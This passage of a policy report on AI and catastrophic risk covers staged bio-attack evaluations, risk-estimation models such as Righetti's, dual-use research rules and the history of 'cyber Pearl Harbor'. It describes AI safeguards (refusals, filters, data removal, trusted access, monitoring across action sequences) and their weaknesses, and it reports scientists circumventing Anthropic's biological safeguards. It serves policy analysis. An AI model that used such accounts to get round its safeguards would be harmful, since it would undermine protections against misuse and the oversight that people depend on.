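Evaluators also face a problem that better statistics will not solve. The closer a test comes to a complete attack, the more it resembles instructions for one. Ackerman and colleagues give the full list of tasks only to people they have vetted, since it could serve as a blueprint. OpenAI had used five different agents for the same reason. Tests are fragmented partly to keep these studies safe, and critics who ask for research on every stage of an attack need to explain how to do it without creating the danger they want to measure. Harmless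 substitutes are the obvious solution for laboratory work, but they are harder to devise for secrecy or the decision to attack.

Companies still organise their tests by stage. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum listed six steps, and credited similar schemes from OpenAI, a British think tank and the WMDP benchmark. The newest guidance moves towards testing several steps together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, which cites work up to July 2026, recommends testing AI agents in combination with specialised biological software, because together they may do things that neither can do alone. It also advises companies to look for signs of misuse across a sequence of actions, since each request may look harmless by itself.

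When an agent carries out many steps for its user, its chances of success at each step multiply, as they do for a human attacker. If it is 95% reliable at each of 20 steps and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete all 20 about 36% of the time. Raising its reliability to 99%, a gain of four percentage points on a test of single steps, would increase that to about 82%.

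## Reasoning about rare and extreme attacks

An attack that needs many stages to go right will usually fail. Many people who worry about such attacks accept this, but argue that even a tiny chance of success justifies great effort to prevent it because the consequences would be terrible. How much effort is justified depends on how tiny the chance is, which is very hard to estimate.

### Expected value and the one percent doctrine

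The standard way to compare a rare disaster with a common one is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If an attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill a million people, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. By this measure it is as bad as a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year, even though in almost every year the attack kills nobody.

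A precaution is worth only as much as the harm it prevents. One that cut the chance of this attack by a tenth would save 100 lives a year on average, so it would be worth about what a government would pay to save 100 lives in some other way. The argument from terrible consequences is therefore sound, but it justifies only a limited amount of effort. It also becomes less reliable as the probability shrinks, because few people can tell a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance, and that difference changes the value of the precaution a hundredfold.

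The journalist Ron Suskind attributed a different rule to Dick Cheney in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). During a November 2001 discussion of bin Laden's contacts with Pakistani nuclear scientists, Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty.

Cheney's rule of treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by a hundred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2003 there was a 1% chance that Iraq would give terrorists a weapon that killed a million people, and that an invasion would prevent this. The invasion would save 10,000 lives on average, far fewer than the roughly 200,000 Iraqi civilians who died in the war and its aftermath. Under Cheney's rule, it would count as saving a million, and the war would look worthwhile.

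The two rules lead to the same decision when the response is cheap. A 1% chance of a nuclear-armed al-Qaeda easily justifies sending investigators to Pakistan under either one. The choice of rule matters when the response is expensive or creates dangers of its own. Bergen notes in the CTC Sentinel that the Iraq war helped to ally some of Saddam Hussein's officials with members of al-Qaeda, the alliance the invasion was meant to prevent. If that outcome also had a 1% chance beforehand, Cheney's rule would have required officials to treat it as certain too, leaving them no way to choose whether to invade.

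Cheney's instinct had some merit, since the September attacks had just shown how badly officials could underestimate a threat. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Bergen quotes, had warned in 1962 that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The risk of underestimation is a reason to raise a low estimate of a threat's probability, but Cheney's rule makes the estimate irrelevant once it reaches 1%.

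### How the forecasts fared

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) described the survey as something less than a scientific poll. The median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. For a radiological attack, the medians were 25% and 40%. Answers varied widely, with nine experts putting the five-year chance of a nuclear attack at 50% or more and six putting it at or near zero.

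Lugar wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk of an attack with weapons of mass destruction "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten, though he had never asked for that combined risk. He warned that nobody could calculate it by simply compounding the four separate risks, because they were not independent. Yet compounding gives almost exactly his ten-year figure. If nuclear, biological and chemical attacks each have a 20% chance and a radiological attack has a 40% chance, the chance of at least one is 69%. If the same conditions tend to produce several kinds of attack, the true combined chance would be lower.

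No nuclear attack followed in those ten years, and no radiological attack on a city. A December 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) observed that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to prove right. The record on chemical weapons is less clear. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used its chlorine bombs in this period, and in August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. Lugar's combined figure seems to have covered governments as well as terrorists, so the ten-year forecast arguably came true, though a state carried out the worst attack.

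In December 2008 a commission led by two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent, predicted that terrorists would probably attack with a biological or nuclear weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reported that the prediction drew more attention and more criticism than the commission's 15 recommendations. No such attack happened, unless one counts the letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, that people mailed to American officials in 2013, which killed nobody.

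One failed prediction proves little, since an event with a 51% chance fails to happen almost half the time. The commission's warning may also have prompted precautions that helped prevent an attack. But high estimates were useful to people who wanted governments to do more. Almost four-fifths of Lugar's experts thought their own country was spending too little to prevent the spread of these weapons, and none thought it was spending too much.

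Calculating the risk step by step did not settle how likely nuclear terrorism was. In 2006 Matthew Bunn of Harvard published a model that combined the number of groups trying, how often they tried and their chances of success at each step. With one illustrative set of values, it gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), the political scientist John Mueller listed 20 barriers that a terrorist group would have to overcome. He calculated that a group with an even chance at each barrier would have about a one-in-a-million chance of overcoming all 20.

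The estimates differ partly because Mueller's is for one attempt and Bunn's covers a decade of attempts by several groups. But even 100 attempts at Mueller's odds would give only a one-in-10,000 chance. Whether the barriers are independent matters much more, and they probably aren't, because competent groups tend to do well at every stage. If any group that overcame the first ten barriers almost always overcame the rest, Mueller's one in a million would become about one in 1,000. Bunn's result is just as open to challenge, because nobody had good data on how many groups were seriously trying.

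### What the absence of an attack shows

Bunn's 29% estimate implies a 71% chance of a decade without a nuclear attack, and so about a 50% chance of two decades without one, which is what followed. Under Mueller's odds, that outcome was almost certain. The record therefore favours Mueller, but only by about two to one, and by less if governments reduced the danger by guarding nuclear material better, as Bunn had urged.

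The same reasoning applies to biological attacks. No biological attack is known to have caused mass deaths in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. The table gives the chance of going 25 years without such an attack at different levels of annual risk.

| Annual chance of an attack | Chance of 25 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Someone who in 2001 thought 10% and 1% equally plausible should now be about 92% confident in the lower figure, while someone who thought 1% and 0.1% equally plausible should be only 56% confident in the lower one. The absence of such attacks since then is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it barely distinguishes between the much lower figures that forecasters now tend to give.

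The record of past attacks also comes from a world without capable AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". How far such inference misleads here depends on whether past attacks were rare because people lacked the skill or because they lacked the interest.

### Righetti's model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate an annual risk from tests of AI models. It considers attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, make and release a known virus. Righetti counts an attack as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

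The calculation resembles the stage formula but also includes the number of people and how many of them would try. Righetti multiplies six quantities for each of three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM, and everybody else. Arrows in the table mark values that rise in a scenario Righetti calls "AI Lab & Ops Coach".

| Quantity | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
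|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside ideal conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

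Two test results define the scenario. In a laboratory trial, AI would have to add ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. In a planning exercise, judges would have to give the graduates' AI-assisted plans an average of seven out of nine, about twice what RAND's internet-only teams scored in 2023. The Active Site trial found no gain on its main measure, and its tasks were easier than making influenza, so the models of mid-2025 were probably well short of the laboratory threshold.

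For the number of people in the model, Righetti started with American data on degrees, estimated how many degree holders are of working age and could afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the world. This number is one of the model's better-supported quantities.

**Laboratory success** is the chance of making the virus given a working laboratory and no police interference, and it depends heavily on persistence. Of the would-be attackers who work for at least a month, Righetti expects about a third to last three months and 8% to last a year. Experts' forecasts implied that 63% of the successes among science graduates would come from people who kept going for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate by much, AI would have to speed up the work enough that people who give up after three to six months could succeed before then.

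Righetti also estimates the share of capable people who would succeed outside ideal conditions, where they must obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. The summary tables label this figure as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the detailed section and the calculation treat it as the share who succeed. The figure does not rise in the AI scenario, even though half of that scenario is help with operations, because Righetti assumes that AI would also bring less exceptional people to this stage, roughly cancelling out the help.

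Righetti estimates how many people would try to make a virus as a weapon, counting anyone who would spend at least a month on it in a given year. Past cases suggested about 0.01 people per million science graduates. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1, and some forecasters' estimates were as high as 100. Righetti settled on 0.03 but used a rate ten times higher for people with doctorates, partly because they know more about such weapons and have a better chance of success. Amodei, by contrast, suggests that the most able people are the least willing.

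**Becoming an epidemic.** Righetti puts the chance that known viruses include suitable ones at 40%, the chance that the attacker picks one at 50%, and the chance that it then spreads at 80%. Their product is 16%, which Righetti rounds to "about 20%" in the model.

**Deaths.** The average of 2.5 million comes from natural epidemics, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

Multiplying the table's entries for each group and adding the results gives a 0.16% annual chance of an epidemic without AI coaching and 1.1% with it, close to Righetti's published 0.15% and 1.05%. But multiplying the calculated chances by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 and 28,000 deaths a year, twice the published 2,000 and 14,000.

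The difference comes from Righetti's simulation, which drew a value for each quantity from a range of plausible ones, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times. The published death figures are medians, the middle results of those runs. The 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards, and the middle of its range is about one million.

Righetti calls the results "expected deaths", but strictly speaking an expected value is an average. The published ranges are very lopsided, running from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year at baseline and from about 1,200 to 305,000 with AI coaching. A rough calculation from those ranges suggests averages of 7,000 to 9,000 at baseline and 40,000 to 80,000 with coaching. Figures like these are probably the right ones for a cost-benefit decision. Nearly every year would bring no deaths, since the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%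 at baseline, or one in about 670 years, and 1.05% with coaching, or one in about 95 years.

In another scenario, AI also helps identify a more dangerous virus. The annual chance rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the median toll rises to about 52,000 deaths because each epidemic kills more people.

### What drives the result

Without AI coaching, people with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk in the table, despite being by far the smallest group. With coaching, science graduates account for about 60%. The largest change is in the graduates' rate of laboratory success, which rises from 1% to 11% and is the quantity a trial can measure.

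People's willingness to attempt an attack matters nearly as much, and no trial can measure it. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for everyone without a doctorate, reasoning that more people would try if they thought it would work. With the original rates, the table would give an annual risk of about 0.7% with coaching instead of 1.1%. Nearly half the increase in risk therefore depends on a guess about how AI would affect people's intentions.

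Righetti's own tests show the same interaction. Raising graduates' laboratory success alone to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their willingness alone to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000.

Willingness is also one of the two main sources of uncertainty, along with the small chance of an exceptionally deadly epidemic. Researchers seem unlikely to be able to narrow the uncertainty about willingness much. For example, only about eight American ricin incidents this century are public, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend to use ricin. Police and intelligence agencies may know more.

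### The reviewers and the expert survey

Righetti asked six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, to go through the model and give their own figures. The specialists included Gary Ackerman, Rocco Casagrande and Kathleen Vogel, whose work on terrorism and biological weapons reaches different conclusions. Their ranges sometimes did not overlap.

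| | Righetti | Median reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Annual chance with AI coaching | 1.05% | 0.6% |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths a year with AI coaching | 14,000 | 8,000 |

The specialist reviewers differed from Righetti most over how many people AI would enable. They estimated that AI would raise the number of people able to make and release a virus from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000. Some reviewers declined to raise the willingness figures, and one called doing so "too speculative". Their broad agreement with Righetti on the baseline is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before answering.

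The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, whose participants had not seen the model. It asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several stated levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

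These figures look similar to Righetti's, but they describe a different event. The survey included laboratory accidents and attacks by anyone, which should make its figures higher, but its death threshold was ten times as high, which should make them lower. Righetti used some of the survey's answers to build the model, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent.

Later, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 forecasters before the results of the Active Site trial came out, and 65 of them again afterwards. AI had helped novices less than the forecasters expected. After learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a reasonable response to one trial of models that were already becoming outdated.

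The virologists made the least accurate predictions about the trial. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices without AI and 40% of those with it would complete the main tasks, but fewer than 7% of either group did. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but this is a reason for caution about any estimate that rests mainly on the subject expertise of the people who gave it. The middle half of the forecasters' initial answers on outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference.

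### Precision and guesswork

Critics object that models like Righetti's make guesses look like measurements. Lugar's combined figure of 50% illustrates the danger. CBS News reported it as something the experts had "concluded". A 2005 thesis, quoted in a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) review of how later writers used the survey, attributes it to "some of the nation's leading experts". Righetti, who is careful about uncertainty elsewhere, also writes that the experts estimated 50%. None of these accounts mentions that the figure was Lugar's own reading of answers to other questions. Later writers could just as easily repeat Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths without its range.

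Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, and that when the possible outcomes are unknown, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". Righetti avoids some of this problem by modelling one narrow kind of attack. Righetti describes the result as more like a lower bound on the total biological risk, so a reader who takes it for the total will probably underestimate the risk.

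Even so, Carpenter and colleagues want more estimates. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance specialists, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this. The government requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, though in the published exercise they estimate only the damage, not the probability of an attack.

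The main reply to the critics is that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. A company that releases a capable model without safeguards is acting as if the risk were small, and one that withholds it is acting as if the risk were large. Others can challenge the guess only once someone states it. For instance, a sceptic who accepts the rest of Righetti's model would have to think that willing attackers are about 100 times rarer than Righetti does to bring the risk with AI coaching down to one in 10,000 a year. People can use past cases to argue about whether attackers are that rare.

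Some decisions also need much less precision than the estimates appear to have. Using an American government figure for the value of preventing a death, Righetti puts the harm from 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed half of that harm would be worth having even if the estimate were nearly 50 times too high. A restriction on AI that cost $100 billion a year would be much harder to judge, because its value could depend on whether 0.03 or 0.06 graduates in a million would try to start an epidemic.

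## Dual-use research rules as a precedent for restricting AI outputs

As a safeguard, AI developers already have their models withhold certain biological information from most users. Much of the burden falls on scientists who want the information for legitimate work. Biologists and governments have argued since 2001 about restricting research itself in a similar way, and the rules they produced are the closest precedent for limiting what AI models tell people. Those rules cover *dual-use research of concern*, which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm.

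### The Fink report

A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink wrote the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. The committee warned that someone might steal a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory or use published research to make a new one. Congress had begun to address theft by regulating select agents, but no country had a body with the authority to decide, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

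The committee proposed reviewing seven classes of experiment, those that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen evade detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The roughly 400 local committees that already reviewed genetic engineering under federal guidelines would also review these experiments and send difficult cases to a national committee. Scientists and journals would decide for themselves what to publish, with help from a new advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government created in 2004.

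Fink's committee endorsed a Reagan administration principle that basic research should be as unrestricted as possible and that the government should classify whatever it needs to control. It opposed a middle category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology because vague rules might drive scientists away from biodefence research. It considered losing these scientists a greater danger "at present" than accidentally publishing something harmful. AI companies now work mostly in this middle category, since the information they restrict is usually unclassified and often already published.

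### The H5N1 papers

The advisory board proposed a review system in 2007, but according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* it had still received no official response in late 2011. By then the scientists Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread from person to person.

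In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes how Science and Nature would print the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments, while authorised researchers would receive the rest. AI companies now apply the same idea, that some true and useful information should go only to people with a good reason for having it.

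Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified to receive the details or for sending them across borders. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 acknowledged that building one quickly would be hard, and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board considered revised versions and changed its mind, voting for publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to six for Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full that year.

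Redaction was a poor solution here because the mutations that might help someone make a pandemic virus were also the ones health officials wanted to look for in birds. Without a way to share them selectively, the board had to choose between withholding them from those officials and accepting the risk of misuse.

### Research policy from 2012 to 2026

Shortly after the March vote, the government issued a policy on federally funded research. It called for special scrutiny only of projects that involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The funder would then weigh a project's risks and benefits, and could refuse to fund it. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous.

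A new review for work on potential pandemic pathogens replaced the health department's pause in 2017, but only four projects went through it in seven years. Reviewers approved two with changes, let one go ahead without its riskiest parts and rejected one. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals who answered a survey question said their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the relevant work. Reason (2025) reported a long-standing complaint that these policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

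In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) argued that the "dual use" label had not clearly identified which research needed extra scrutiny. They also observed that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. That shift makes the later policies a weaker precedent for restricting AI outputs, because refusing to answer a stranger's question does little to prevent an accident in a professional laboratory.

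In May 2024, the Biden administration combined the policies into one, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace it. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by seven outcomes much like the Fink committee's classes, without a list of agents. An independent body will review proposals that might fall under the ban. Trump's order had suspended funding for such borderline work, and the suspension continues until agencies have set up the reviews and written their guidance, which is due by January 2027.

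The policy largely exempts work that stays on a computer. A scientist may use AI to design a new pathogen unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when there are plans to make the pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will instead convene officials to monitor how AI and biology are developing together.

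### Four instruments and their AI counterparts

Each of the main instruments of research oversight has a rough counterpart in AI.

| In research | In AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper before publication | Having a model refuse a request | A journal cannot take back a published method, but a company can change its model's answers at any time |
| Lists of agents and effects | Filters for hazardous topics | Reviewers read a full plan; a filter may have only a few sentences to go on |
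| Registering laboratories and vetting their staff | Trusted-access programmes | Registration controls pathogens, and trusted access controls advice |
| Redacting a paper | Removing training data | Redaction takes out a few details; data removal can take out much of a subject |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes methods for reducing the misuse of AI in biology, along with their weaknesses. Training a model to refuse requests does not remove the underlying knowledge, and some users may still find a way to reach it. Filters can block legitimate scientific questions. The Forum also lists a proposal to train a model on plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures. No reputable journal could publish false instructions, and a model trained on them might mislead honest researchers too.

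Trusted access comes closest to what the advisory board wanted in 2011. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out a plan to give vetted institutions, such as government laboratories and universities, access to stronger biological models, including GPT-Rosalind, which the company introduced in April 2026. OpenAI can monitor how these institutions use the models and can narrow or withdraw their access, whereas a journal could not have taken back Fouchier's methods after sending them to an approved scientist.

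The Fink committee thought it impractical to identify or control everyone in the United States with relevant training. OpenAI doesn't need to do either, because it only has to decide whom its models will help. It could still approve the wrong person, as the Army did with Bruce Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters.

OpenAI's plan also borrows a definition that officials had written for research funding and applies it to an AI service. A footnote excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from the approved uses, "as defined in EO 14292" or any later government framework. OpenAI's rule is in one respect stricter than the government's, because it covers designing and planning such research, which the July 2026 policy mostly does not cover until someone proposes to make the pathogen.

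In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the AI counterpart of redaction. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. They found those documents by searching for suspect terms, and in one version a second AI model then decided which of them to keep in the training data. The stricter version, which used the search alone, removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did worse on questions about risky biology but no worse on general tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of relevant text. This made them more than ten times as resistant as models given safeguards after training.

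The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for instance through a search tool. This is a weakness, but it also makes data removal less of a burden for legitimate scientists, who could give the model the papers they need. The experiment used small models and a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so the result may not hold for frontier models, which are better at working out missing facts from related ones.

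### Where the analogy strains

The reviewer of a research proposal knows who the scientist is, what the plan is and where the work will happen. Under the July 2026 policy, the review body has about 90 days to make a recommendation. OpenAI says more than 900 million people use its AI every week, and its filters have to screen their questions within moments, usually with little information about who is asking.

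Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten in every million conversations about biology are malicious, and that a filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations in every million. Research review seems to have had the opposite problem, since it examined only four projects in seven years.

Research rules also apply to a particular experiment with a foreseeable result, whereas a language model has general abilities. Working out why cells are dying is as useful for making a vaccine as for making a weapon, so a list of forbidden outcomes helps little when someone asks about a routine step. The advisory board defined dual-use research of concern as work that others could "directly" misapply, which would exclude much of the laboratory coaching people worry AI could give.

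The H5N1 dispute was about new knowledge. A model mostly explains what is already public, and the danger is that it explains this well enough to help someone who could not have found or understood it alone. Developers therefore measure uplift, the added ability a model gives such a person, whereas the board asked what a paper would reveal. The board's question would apply more directly to models that make original discoveries in biology.

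American policies on dual-use research have depended on federal money, so privately funded laboratories have mostly been free to ignore them. An AI company has more control than a funder as long as the model runs on the company's own computers. If the company releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it gives up nearly all of that control. Anyone can then modify the model and run it without monitoring, and nobody can recall the copies.

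O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to be six to twelve months behind closed ones. In December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months. Refusals and trusted access may therefore keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for only a few months, unless the developers of open models remove it before release.

### The toxic-molecule study

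In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a short paper in Nature Machine Intelligence about their company's drug-discovery model. The model normally avoided toxic molecules, but for a conference on the security implications of new science, they had it look for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules that it predicted would be more poisonous than VX. The team made none of the molecules and did not publish the list.

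No American policy on dual-use research would have stopped the scientists, because those policies cover pathogens and biological toxins, and nerve agents are chemicals. The July 2026 policy would also have exempted the study as computer-only work. That left the decision to the scientists and the journal, much as the Fink committee had recommended for biology.

Publishing the study alerted people with bad intentions that a common kind of software could do this with little effort, but it also alerted other developers, who could hardly guard their own tools against a danger they had not considered. Urbina and colleagues suggested offering such models through an online service, with code and data available on request, an approach close to what AI companies now call trusted access.

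They seem to have been right to publish. Their warning did not depend on the list of molecules, so they could withhold the list, whereas the H5N1 scientists could not easily separate their findings from the mutations. The added danger was also limited, because the predictions might be wrong and someone would still have to make the chemicals. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-generated biological designs, which someone has to produce and test before anyone knows whether they work. The decision would have been harder if the danger had come from one simple molecule, because the team might not have been able to convince anyone without revealing it.

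AI developers can often make the same separation by letting a model describe a danger in general terms but withhold the specifics. A general description would be enough for most journalists and legislators, but a scientist developing a treatment may need the specifics.

### The cost to researchers

The Fink committee feared that restrictions would discourage useful research, and the newest policy has raised that concern again. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported experts' concerns that the July 2026 restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The loss of research is hard to measure because nobody counts the experiments that scientists never propose.

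A scientist who cannot get funding may lose a whole project, while one whose AI model refuses a question can try a textbook, a colleague or another model. Each refusal therefore does less harm than a loss of funding, but refusals affect many more people, and the harm will grow as scientists rely on AI for more of their work. Trusted access reduces this harm mainly for people at institutions that the AI company recognises. A researcher at a small university abroad may have an equally good reason for asking but no easy way to prove it.

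In September 2026, Anthropic blocked some scientists who, according to the Congressional Research Service, had circumvented its biological safeguards, including its limits on use from certain regions. The company did not claim that they intended harm. People doing ordinary research under rules that are too strict could behave the same way as people in a weapons programme, and an AI company may struggle to tell the two apart.

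### Controlling materials

A person with perfect instructions for making a virus from its genetic sequence still needs the DNA. Laboratories usually order it from manufacturers, which can check both the sequence and the customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations took the first steps towards such screening after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002.

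The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to limit the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". Trump's May 2025 order also required a replacement for that framework. In a June 2026 letter to Congress, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduced, scientists, technologists and former officials asked for mandatory screening and warned that AI might erode the "knowledge barriers" that had kept biological weapons from bad actors. The signatories included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, according to Nextgov. Both men's companies restrict information, and their signatures implied that this might not be enough.

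The White House issued its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Laboratory machines that make DNA may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, although bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them.

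Screening DNA orders has advantages over restricting what AI models explain. Suppliers receive far fewer orders than AI companies receive questions, and each order comes from a customer with a delivery address. Many people have an innocent reason to ask about a dangerous pathogen, but few need its DNA. Screening also works against someone who learned from a library or an open-weight model, because they still need physical DNA, which can't be downloaded.

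AI may also make screening harder. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would not detect. NIST will test those tools and set the standards for them under the November policy.

Even a control on materials depends partly on withholding information. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 that include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, at little cost or inconvenience to legitimate buyers. They also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

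The Fink committee warned that American research rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted similar ones. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that screening could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want to sell to Americans would have to meet American requirements. That pressure would have much less effect on a foreign developer that gives away its model's weights, since it may have no American sales to lose.

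## "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and AI cyber risk

Governments can regulate the companies that sell DNA, but a cyber attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Controls on materials therefore have almost no counterpart in computer security, and more depends on what AI models will help users do. Decades before those models existed, American officials were describing the worst-case cyberattack as a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

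### The phrase and what it predicts

Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 brought the United States into the Second World War. The computer security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, but the phrase took some years to catch on. For *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, the journalist David Perera (2012) searched a news database and found no use of it before June 1996, when CIA director John Deutch warned of such attacks on vital information systems.

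In 1998 a group of hackers called L0pht told senators that a few skilled people with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities. A statement in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing that year urged the country not to wait for an "electronic Pearl Harbor or Oklahoma City". Actual incidents were much smaller. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Swedish hacker jammed Miami's emergency telephone lines in 1997. A Swedish court tried the hacker as a juvenile and imposed a fine worth $345.

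The fear of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", like the fear of biological terrorism, began before September 2001 and grew afterwards. Perera suggested that the September 11 attacks led Americans to expect a surprise attack by every imaginable route, including computers. By 2006 Richard Clarke, a former counterterrorism official, was warning that terrorists might use cyber attacks to shut down power grids and damage nuclear plants.

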